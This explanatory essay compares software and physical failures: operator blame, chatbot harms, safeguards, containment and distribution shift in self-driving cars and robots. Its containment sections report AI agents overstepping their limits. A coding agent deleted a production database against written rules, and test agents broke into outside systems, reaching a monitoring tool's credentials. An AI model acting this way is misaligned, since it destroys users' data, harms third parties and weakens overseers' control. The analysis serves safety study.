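Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display told technicians that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer. From this and other cases, Elish infers when operators are likely to take the blame:

- the accident becomes public at once, before anyone has investigated it;
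- the operator could see that something was wrong, or seemed able to;
- the machine did what its designers had specified.

The Tempe crash fits all three. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Elish's paper appeared before the operator knew whether she would face charges. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody prosecuted the managers who removed the second operator or the engineers who disabled the Volvo's brakes.

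Still, she was only partly a crumple zone. She could have put the phone away, and the rule against using it was reasonable. If there was an injustice, it was that the company had much more control than she did but answered for much less in court.

In the Cruise crash, by comparison, the car had no operator on board, and the consequences fell on the company, which lost its permits. Cruise's poor dealings with regulators also counted against it, so the lack of an operator may not fully explain the outcome.

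### Chatbots and people in crisis

A conversational system can cause harm without moving a machine or having an inattentive operator. A dark reply that a novelist takes as good role play may deepen the despair of someone thinking about suicide, who may also be the least able to recognize it as a bad answer.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the service made him emotionally dependent, engaged him in sexual conversations, and did nothing to get him help when he wrote about suicide.

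In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not find that a chatbot had caused his death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Because the case produced no verdict on what caused the death, it is better evidence of what can be alleged than of what happened.

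Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025. The change reduces minors' exposure without making the model safer, much like a fence around an industrial robot. The restriction works only as well as the company can tell who is under 18.

An experiment provides better evidence that the recipient matters. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025), Kempermann and colleagues collected financial and health advice from three leading chatbots for imaginary users with different levels of vulnerability. Evaluators rated the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale, with or without knowing the user's circumstances. For the most vulnerable users, the same answers scored 5 (safe) when evaluators didn't know the circumstances and 3 (somewhat unsafe) when they did.

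The researchers repeated the test with prompts in which users explained their situation, using the details that people said they would disclose, and found no significant improvement. The study was exploratory. It measured judgements of risk rather than injuries and did not cover people in crisis, so it can't show how often chatbots harm people. But it held the output constant and changed only the recipient, which neither a lawsuit nor a crash investigation can do.

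### What the view predicts

Critics complain, with some reason, that the sociotechnical view can explain any accident afterwards but can't predict one. If the people around the system include designers, managers and regulators, every failure has a human cause and no accident could count as evidence against the view. The Tempe crash also shows how hard it is to say which person or part decided the outcome, because an attentive operator, Volvo's own braking system or better tracking software would each probably have saved Herzberg or reduced her injuries.

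The view becomes testable if it covers only the people who operate the system, receive its outputs or stand near it. It then predicts that the harm from the same error by the same machine will vary with things an investigator can measure in advance.

Operators' attention is the easiest factor to measure. If the people around the system decide the outcome, operators should look away more as uneventful hours add up, and less when a colleague or a live monitor is watching them. Uber could have used its cameras to check this before anybody died. The 18 phone violations it found don't reliably show how often operators looked away, because managers mostly checked after someone had complained.

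The power to refuse can be measured by the share of wrong outputs that somebody corrects before they take effect. In Michigan, a reviewer who caught even half of the false accusations before the state acted on them would have spared about 20,000 people, with no change to the software. A trial that gave only some claimants such a review would measure the benefit. On vulnerability, Kempermann and colleagues have already shown that knowing who the recipient is changes how dangerous an answer looks. The next step would be to test whether this knowledge also helps predict who gets hurt.

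Elish's conditions predict blame rather than harm, and they predicted it well in Tempe. That single success is weak evidence, especially because reporters were already discussing possible charges when the paper came out.

The view should also fail when people have too little time to act, because training, role and authority can matter only if people have time to use them. Knight Capital's staff had time to act both before and after the market opened, so what they read and what they were allowed to switch off made a great difference. An operator who gets an alarm 0.2 seconds before a collision can do almost nothing, however well trained she is or however attentive she is from then on.

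## Whether a failure can be stopped or undone in time

Having time to act is also the main reason people give for thinking that software failures are easier to contain than physical ones. A company can make a program wait for approval, run it on copies of files, or restore yesterday's data from a backup, but a hospital can't undo the loss of a leg. The argument is right about many failures, but it depends on somebody noticing in time and on there being a good copy of whatever the program destroys.

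### How loss grows with time

A simple model separates harm that builds up while a failure continues from harm that nobody can repair:

loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop) + what cannot be restored

The multiplied part is the running loss, which grows while the failure continues. The rest is permanent loss, such as an injury or a leaked secret, which may be complete in an instant. Each harm should be counted as only one of the two.

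Suppose an AI customer-service agent wrongly issues 20 refunds a minute, each for $50. Staff notice after 60 minutes and take another 6 to decide what to do and shut it down. By then the agent has refunded $66,000 ($1,000 a minute for 66 minutes). The company has a record of all 1,320 refunds and can try to reclaim the money. If it recovers 70%, it still loses $19,800 and has annoyed several hundred customers.

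Noticing the failure sooner would save far more here than stopping the agent faster. Halving the 6 minutes it takes to stop the agent would save $3,000, while halving the 60 minutes it takes to notice the failure would save $30,000. A cap of 5 refunds a minute would cut the loss to $16,500 if staff still noticed after an hour. But they might notice only when $60,000 was missing from an account. The capped agent would take 240 minutes to reach that total, and the loss would be $61,500 by the time it was stopped. Holding every refund for a day before paying it would bring the loss close to zero, though honest customers would have to wait too.

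Suppose an automated forklift turns the wrong way and crushes a worker's foot half a second later. People usually need about a second to react, so nobody could stop the truck in time. Pressing the emergency stop after three seconds may prevent a second injury, but the damage to the foot is permanent. Only safeguards that work before the forklift moves, or automatically within a fraction of a second, could have prevented the injury.

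Some physical failures happen more slowly. If a faulty controller heats a chemical reactor by 1°C a minute, and the reactor is safe for another 40°C, its operators have 40 minutes to stop it. Knight Capital, at its average rate of loss, lost about $400 million in that much time.

### What each safeguard depends on

The table compares common safeguards for software with those for machines.

| Safeguard | What it does | Works only if |
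|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Holds an action until a person agrees | The person has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse |
| Sandbox | Confines a program to an isolated environment | The program can't get out, and nothing valuable is inside |
| Trial run | Reports what a command would do without doing it | Somebody checks the report, and the real command behaves the same way |
| Rate limit | Caps the number or size of actions | No single action is disastrous |
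| Log | Records what happened | Somebody reads it, and the program can't alter it |
| Backup | Keeps a copy of data | The copy is recent, complete and out of the failure's reach |
| Emergency stop | Halts a machine | Somebody can trigger it in time, and stopping is safe |
| Barrier | Keeps people away from a machine | People stay on their side of it |
| Independent protection layer | Prevents harm even if the controller is wrong | The fault that misleads the controller doesn't disable the layer |

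With an approval step for the refund agent, one reviewer would have three seconds for each refund, so it may not be the safest choice. A trial run has a similar weakness, since its report helps only if the program or a person waits for it before going ahead.

A drone in flight or a robot arm carrying a load may have no safe state to stop in, whereas halting a program usually leaves nothing in motion. ISO 12100, the machine-safety standard, treats an emergency stop as a supplement to guards, not a replacement for them.

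Chemical plants rely on independent protection layers because their engineers expect controllers to fail. A typical layer is a shut-off valve that has its own pressure sensor and closes regardless of what the main computer commands. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that these layers should stay independent as plants give AI more authority. He would let AI optimize, advise and coordinate, but never change shutdown settings or switch off a safeguard. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, bases his argument on engineering practice and gives no data on accidents involving AI.

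Accidents are more likely when a controller and its safeguards can fail together. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10 years, staff miss the alarm one time in 10, and the shut-off valve sticks one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the plant has 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years. But if one controller failure in 100 also disables both the alarm and the valve, perhaps because all three share a network, those shared failures alone cause an accident every 1,000 years.

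Software can have independent layers too, but its owners often don't know whether they are independent until something goes wrong.

### A deleted database that came back

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. Its founder described the failure in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). During a routine task in a test environment, the agent sent a single command that removed the live data and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

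By the time Crane found out, stopping the agent would have achieved nothing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the database, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway, the company that hosted the database, still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

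Crane confirmed on the Monday that the deleted data had been recovered, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, whether or not a customer arranges backups. The command had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

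PocketOS's loss grew for about three days after a nine-second failure. The data came back, but by then the rental firms had done the emergency work and their customers had waited at the counter. For a deletion, the running loss therefore continues until somebody restores the data, so the model should include "time to restore" alongside its other times.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the agent's access key could have been narrower, but on either account it allowed far more than the task required. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit a key to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice clear.

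PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, so the list is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, but the deletion itself is much better evidence that written rules weren't enough. Crane concludes that the systems receiving an agent's commands have to enforce the limits, which is similar to Koelemij's advice for chemical plants.

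Railway had a good safeguard, but it covered only deletions made through its website. Anyone who deleted the same data there had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the command directly had no such delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

### How markets stop a runaway program

Financial markets have long used safeguards to stop software. These act before an order leaves a firm, after the firm's program has begun to go wrong, or across a whole exchange. All the programs in these cases except Tyler Capital's followed fixed rules.

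A pre-trade limit checks each order and rejects it if it is too large or too far from the market price. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to US markets to have such controls. Knight's $2 million limit couldn't block an order, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule.

Blocking part of a mistaken order can limit the harm without preventing it, as happened at Citigroup in London. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. The controls and the cancellation kept 99.7% of the order off the market, but the firm sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended.

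British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024. They found that it had no hard block that would have rejected the trader's whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. A warning that people can dismiss is an approval step, and like any other, it may not stop a mistake if they approve without checking.

A kill switch immediately cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones, but a person may take much longer to decide whether to use it, as Tyler Capital's staff did. The switch also can't undo trades already made.

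Trading halts protect the market when one firm can't or won't stop. In the Flash Crash, prices began to recover just after a five-second pause in E-Mini trading. This suggests that even a very short halt can help, though buyers might have returned without one.

Two later US systems have been used more. One pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, when markets opened sharply lower, it halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. Many of the funds held shares that were hard to price that morning, and the repeated halts made it harder for traders to bring the funds' prices back toward the value of those shares.

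The other system halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It did so four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on 16 March the index still closed 12% down. A pause gives people time to check their information and find buyers, but it can't help much if the news is bad.

A badly designed trading halt can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the system. With only two percentage points between the pause and the close, traders had a strong reason to sell while they still could. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so the halts don't explain the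 whole drop.

### Who decides whether a trade stands

A completed trade is among the easiest actions to reverse, because the exchange records who bought, who sold and at what price. Whether it is reversed depends on rules, and US exchanges treated trades from the Flash Crash very differently from those caused by Knight's error.

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at more than 60% above or below the price just before. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price did not get the shares back. The exchanges chose the cut-off afterwards, so nobody trading that afternoon could have known it.

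That September the SEC approved fixed thresholds. If an event affected between 5 and 19 stocks, exchanges could cancel trades at least 10% away from a reference price. For 20 stocks or more, the threshold was 30%, presumably because a broad move is more likely to reflect real news.

Knight's router traded in 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them. According to press reports, Knight asked for more trades to be cancelled, and Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, refused. By the SEC's count, prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight did most of the trading. The lower threshold would therefore probably have covered several times as many stocks, but it didn't apply because Knight's error had affected so many.

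Refusing to cancel all of Knight's trades was still reasonable. Cancelling them would have taken money from people who had traded in good faith, some of whom had already traded again at the new prices. It would also have given other firms less reason to check that a software update had reached every server. But these reasons concern fairness and incentives, and the exchanges had the records they needed to reverse far more of the trades. Under a different rule, Knight's loss could have been much smaller.

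### AI agents that reached other organizations

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission. The two best-documented cases involve agents OpenAI was running internally.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, though it didn't yet know whose (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intrusion was carried out by models it had been testing for hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards removed.

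The other case involved a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to files that were not public. The Australian government announced the breach on 24 September (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

| System | Began | Noticed | Disclosed | Who was affected |
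|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August at OpenAI; 11 September at Services Australia | 10 September to the agency; 24 September to the public | Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| Hugging Face | 8 or 9 July | In the week of 13 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Accounts on four other services | During the same July incident | During OpenAI's later review | 28 July | The account holders and the services |

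The two start dates for the Hugging Face attack come from different accounts. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI's technical report dates the main part of the attack from 8 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives a timeline, based on Hugging Face's records, that runs from 9 to 13 July. The earlier article also reports that the agents reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs but did not breach Modal's own infrastructure.

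OpenAI had a chance to act before any of this. A monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the model's terms, OpenAI noticed something in time, 11 days before the main attack, but made the wrong decision. Stopping the test would probably have prevented the attack, though the staff didn't have the evidence that investigators later put together.

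Hugging Face noticed the attack long before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its agents were the intruders. By then, Hugging Face had stopped them without knowing where they came from.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials the agents had reached. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini said that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services was a trial run, which was lucky because Hugging Face had no control over whether the agents ran those commands for real.

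Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, and it later used AI to reconstruct the attack from those logs in hours rather than the usual days. Its first attempts failed because the safeguards on leading commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. The attack had also peaked between a Saturday and a Monday, so the company changed its alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

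The agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool. A monitor within the agents' reach is hardly an independent safeguard, although reading its credentials isn't the same as switching it off.

### Three months from breach to announcement

The Medicare breach did much less damage and took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia.

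It e-mailed an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the e-mail arrived, and the public heard 97 days after the breach.

OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seems right, since the files included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. He also described the agent's contact with three other government websites as entirely normal. This fits poorly with the later timeline, which begins with the agent trying and failing to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health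 and Welfare.

The delay created more risk than the files involved in the breach. Services Australia's systems did not detect the breach, and the agency didn't know about the weakness in its portal for nearly three months. Anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it during that time, including the 29 days or more after OpenAI knew but before the agency did.

Other companies have reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July). Jose and Thomas write that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of agents accessing outside systems. Companies find many of these cases by searching old records, so there are probably others they haven't found.

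### When software is easier to contain

Failures in virtual settings are easier to stop or undo than physical ones when the system is isolated, somebody reads its logs, and good backups exist beyond its reach. Under those conditions, an agent that ruins a file may cost its owner only a few minutes' work, whereas an injury to a warehouse worker's foot can't be reversed by restoring a backup. PocketOS had such backups without knowing it, so the damage from a nine-second failure lasted a weekend instead of becoming permanent.

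Backups don't help when the harm is disclosure, because the owner still has the data and the harm comes from somebody else having it too. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, which made any stolen copies useless, but it could not make its private code private again. It had to rely on OpenAI to protect or destroy whatever the agents had taken, which a criminal would have been less likely to do. A leaked medical history is worse still, because patients can't change it the way they could change a password.

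A failure is also harder to contain once it reaches outside parties. A company can switch off its own agent, but it can't inspect or repair another organization's servers. Containment then depends on the other organization noticing the failure or the company being willing to admit it. Hugging Face noticed within days, while Services Australia didn't find out until it received an e-mail.

Even a well-kept backup can be useless if a failure is detected too late. Many organizations delete old backups to save money. Suppose an agency keeps backups for 30 days and an agent alters some of its records. If nobody finds out for 54 days, as in the Medicare case, every surviving backup contains the altered records.

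## Whether testing holds when the environment changes

Good testing finds failures before anybody needs a backup or an emergency stop. But a test result describes a system under the test conditions, and it may stop being true when those conditions change, even if the system stays the same. People who think software is easier to contain than physical systems often think it is also easier to test, because engineers can make a copy of a database to test on but can't do the same with a street.

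### How a tested system becomes an untested one

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those it meets in use. It matters because a system's overall failure rate is an average over conditions:

failure rate = sum, over all conditions, of (share of use in that condition × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a delivery robot fails on 1 trip in 10,000 when the pavement is dry and on 1 in 100 when it is icy. In the city where its developers test it, 1 trip in 1,000 is on icy pavement, so the robot fails about 1.1 times in 10,000 trips. In a colder city where 1 trip in 10 is on icy pavement, the same robot fails about 11 times in 10,000.

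Rare conditions also take a long time to test. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a robot fails on fewer than 1 icy trip in 100, they need about 300 icy trips without a failure, which would take about 300,000 trips in the warmer city. They could finish in a week by making ice in a car park, but only if they had thought of testing the robot on ice.

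People can change a system's environment by reacting to the system. Drivers who learn that robotaxis always give way may cut in front of them more often. A bank's fraud filter may work very well in tests on last year's frauds, but blocking those frauds gives criminals a reason to change their methods. More tests on the same frauds won't show what the criminals will do next.

### The operational design domain

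Developers of self-driving cars limit the problem by restricting each car to its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which its automated system is designed to work, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. The industry usually classes driverless robotaxis as Level 4. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving under these conditions, and its makers expect it to manage failures and stop safely without human help.

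A car can easily detect some edges of its domain by checking its position on a map and the time on a clock. Weather is harder, because rain gets heavier gradually and a forecast covers a whole city rather than one dip in a road. The car can also look for signs that it can't handle the conditions, such as two sensors disagreeing or other vehicles no longer behaving as it predicts. A condition that nobody thought to list may not trigger any of these checks.

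A self-driving car that detects it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for should take another route or end the trip early. If conditions change around it, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which may mean slowing down, leaving the road or stopping, depending on the traffic behind it. Developers can set similar limits for software, such as the websites an agent may use or the price range in which a program may trade. A program that goes outside its limits can usually stop and hand the task back to a person, though a trading firm may be left holding shares.

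A self-driving car that stops at the limit of the conditions it can handle may make many needless stops. Suppose its flood detector catches 95% of impassable floods and wrongly flags 1% of harmless puddles, and 1 in 1,000 stretches of standing water is impassable. Out of 100,000 stretches, the car would stop correctly 95 times and needlessly about 1,000 times. Each needless stop may block a lane, so a developer has a reason to let the car slow down and carry on.

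### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

Waymo recalled the driving software of 3,791 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the software slowed but did not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane on higher-speed roads. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) warned that entering such water can cause a loss of control and increase the risk of a crash or injury. The car's sensors had therefore detected a condition at the limit of what the car could safely handle, but its software responded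 wrongly.

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain as an interim remedy. It added weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy in May. The restrictions can work well on roads known to flood, but they offer less protection when a blocked drain floods a road for the first time.

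The company may also have had a warning. WPXI reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April. The chronology in Waymo's recall filing starts on 20 April, after that incident, though the car may have been on a slower road, which the recall doesn't cover.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, 2026). Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that the outage caused a surge in these requests. Remote staff who can keep up on an ordinary day can fall behind when many cars need help at once.

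### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. This is a routine part of city driving, so the environment was not unusual. The failure began with a change to Waymo's software.

Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the release. But schools in Texas and Georgia also reopen in August, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the rise in violations the new release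 caused.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo has deployed the new release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
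| November 2026 | NHTSA asks whether the correction worked |

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency acted on a news report of a Waymo vehicle passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this fault and no collisions. The company validated a correction before installing it, but violations continued after the installation.

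The January case had a different immediate cause. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding. Five human drivers also broke the rule by passing the bus that morning. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

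In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the regulator as also wanting to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is consistent with NHTSA's account if most of the later violations happened during the winter, but it is weak evidence that there were no violations after March, since somebody has to record each one.

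Construction zones caused a similar conflict between rules. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past ramp closure signs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals.

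Avoiding hazards and staying out of a bus's way are both sensible rules, and a test of either one alone would probably have gone well. The trouble came when both applied at once. Like Perrow's interacting parts, rules can combine in far too many ways for testers to stage them all on a real road.

### EnvTrap

A household robot may face a version of this problem whenever somebody moves the furniture. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, a preprint, tested whether robots notice when a small rearrangement makes a familiar action dangerous. They built 143 templates, each with three matched scenes:

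- a safe scene, in which the robot can pull a book off a desk without harm;
- a trap scene, in which a heavy object rests on the book and falls when the robot pulls it;
- a control scene, in which the heavy object stands beside the book, so the desk looks just as unusual but pulling the book is harmless.

The instruction and the objects stay the same, and nothing moves by more than half a metre. Other templates involve a microwave door that swings into something, an obstacle in front of the target, or plastic in a hot pan. A trap had to stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot did nothing and go off if it took the usual action. Five volunteers also had to agree that each layout was plausible.

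The researchers tested five action policies, which turn camera images and usually a spoken or written instruction into movements, and two world models, which predict what will happen next. In simulation, the seven models completed the task without harm in 80.0 to 95.7% of safe scenes. They caused a hazardous outcome in 78.6 to 92.9% of trap scenes, but in at most 1.4% of control scenes. The low rate in control scenes rules out the explanation that the robots were merely confused by an unfamiliar desk.

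The models also behaved almost identically in safe and trap scenes. Their first eight actions were the same in over 90% of pairs. Every model identified the right object to act on. The world models did no better than the others, despite their ability to predict.

In a separate set of paired trials, the researchers used a stricter measure, counting only pairs in which the robot succeeded in the safe scene and caused harm in the trap. The rate was lower, ranging from 55.7 to 87.1% of pairs and averaging about 69%.

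Ten volunteers looked at pictures of 30 scenes, half of them traps, and judged whether the proposed action would be hazardous. They recognized 96.0% of the traps and 95.3% of the safe scenes. This shows the dangers were visible, but it isn't a fair comparison with the robots, because the volunteers knew they were looking for hazards. The test also had no control scenes, so a volunteer could have scored well by calling every odd-looking desk dangerous.

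The failure rates apply only to layouts built to cause failures, so they don't show how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary home. Suppose a robot does 20 tasks a day and 1 task in 1,000 involves such a trap. At the average rate in the study, it would cause an accident about every 60 days. If traps were ten times rarer, it would cause one about every 600 days, and a month of trials in somebody's kitchen would probably find none.

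The study's main results also have no error bars and appear to rest on 140 trap trials per model, which would leave a margin of about 7 percentage points either way for a rate of 80%. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether a robot failed to predict the consequence, misread the scene or carried out its plan badly. Some of the traps depend on a shallow grip, a fast movement or a material that melts, and it is less clear how moving the objects creates those dangers.

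### From simulation to real robots

A simulator approximates friction, weight and contact. It may leave out a worn gripper, a loose cable or glare on a table, so a robot that does well in simulation may do worse in a real room. EnvTrap measures this gap directly by testing three of the same models on physical robots. The table gives percentages of trials, with the simulated figure first and the physical one second.

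| Model | Success in safe scenes | Hazards in trap scenes | Hazards in trap scenes with safety module |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4 → 57.1 | 80.0 → 79.3 | 10.0 → 20.7 |
| π0 | 95.7 → 64.3 | 92.9 → 80.7 | 4.3 → 15.0 |
| RDT | 88.6 → 55.7 | 78.6 → 87.1 | 5.0 → 22.9 |

The simulation overestimated the robots' average success rate in safe scenes by about 30 percentage points, but it predicted the average rate of hazards in the traps almost exactly. The hazard prediction may have been more accurate because a robot can knock something over without finishing its task.

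The comparison isn't perfect, because the physical tests used only one task from each of the seven families. The researchers chose tasks that they could set up and reset safely, and checked first that the robots could do them. This selection should have raised the physical success rates, so the drop is probably real.

The safety module is a separate vision-language model trained on EnvTrap scenes. It checks the camera image and the proposed action, and if it predicts harm, it blocks the action and makes the robot plan again. In simulation, it cut the average rate of hazardous outcomes across the five action policies from 83.4% to 7.2%, while success in safe scenes fell from 87.1% to 82.0%. In tests with two of the policies, hazardous outcomes occurred in 7.1% of trap scenes with the trained module, compared with 20.3% when the same model was prompted to reason about safety but not given this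 training.

Distribution shift also affected the module. It left hazards in about 8% of scenes from templates it had not seen in training, hardly worse than on templates it had seen. But the figure rose to 24.2% for two new hazards that GPT-5, a general language model, designed without seeing the EnvTrap categories. On the physical robots it was 19.5%, about three times the simulated rate for the same models. The module did worst with obstacles in the robot's path, where 35 to 50% of physical trials still ended badly.

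These figures count a blocked action as a success even if the robot then never does the job. The module takes about 0.17 seconds to judge an action, while many robots have to respond within 0.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues run it alongside the robot's controller to avoid a delay. They say it checks irreversible actions before those actions start, but they also argue that blocking the next action is enough. That would be too late for a robot that has already pulled out the book.

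### Whether a virtual environment can be copied exactly

An engineer can copy a self-contained program's code, data and settings, and start a thousand tests from exactly the same point. Nobody can reset a kitchen that exactly, because even a mug lands slightly differently each time a robot puts it down.

The test copy still has to match the original. Knight Capital had to keep only eight servers identical, and it missed one. A larger problem is that most useful programs interact with people and other programs, and a copy can include only a recording of what they did.

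Trading firms often test a strategy by replaying old market data, a method known as backtesting. The recorded prices are accurate, but they don't react to the strategy's own orders. A common rule of thumb for the cost of that reaction is

cost ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

Suppose a share typically moves 2% a day, and a backtest shows a profit of 0.3% per trade for both an order of 1% of the day's volume and an order of 4%. The smaller order costs about 0.2%, which leaves a profit of about 0.1%. The larger order costs about 0.4%, which turns the profit into a loss.

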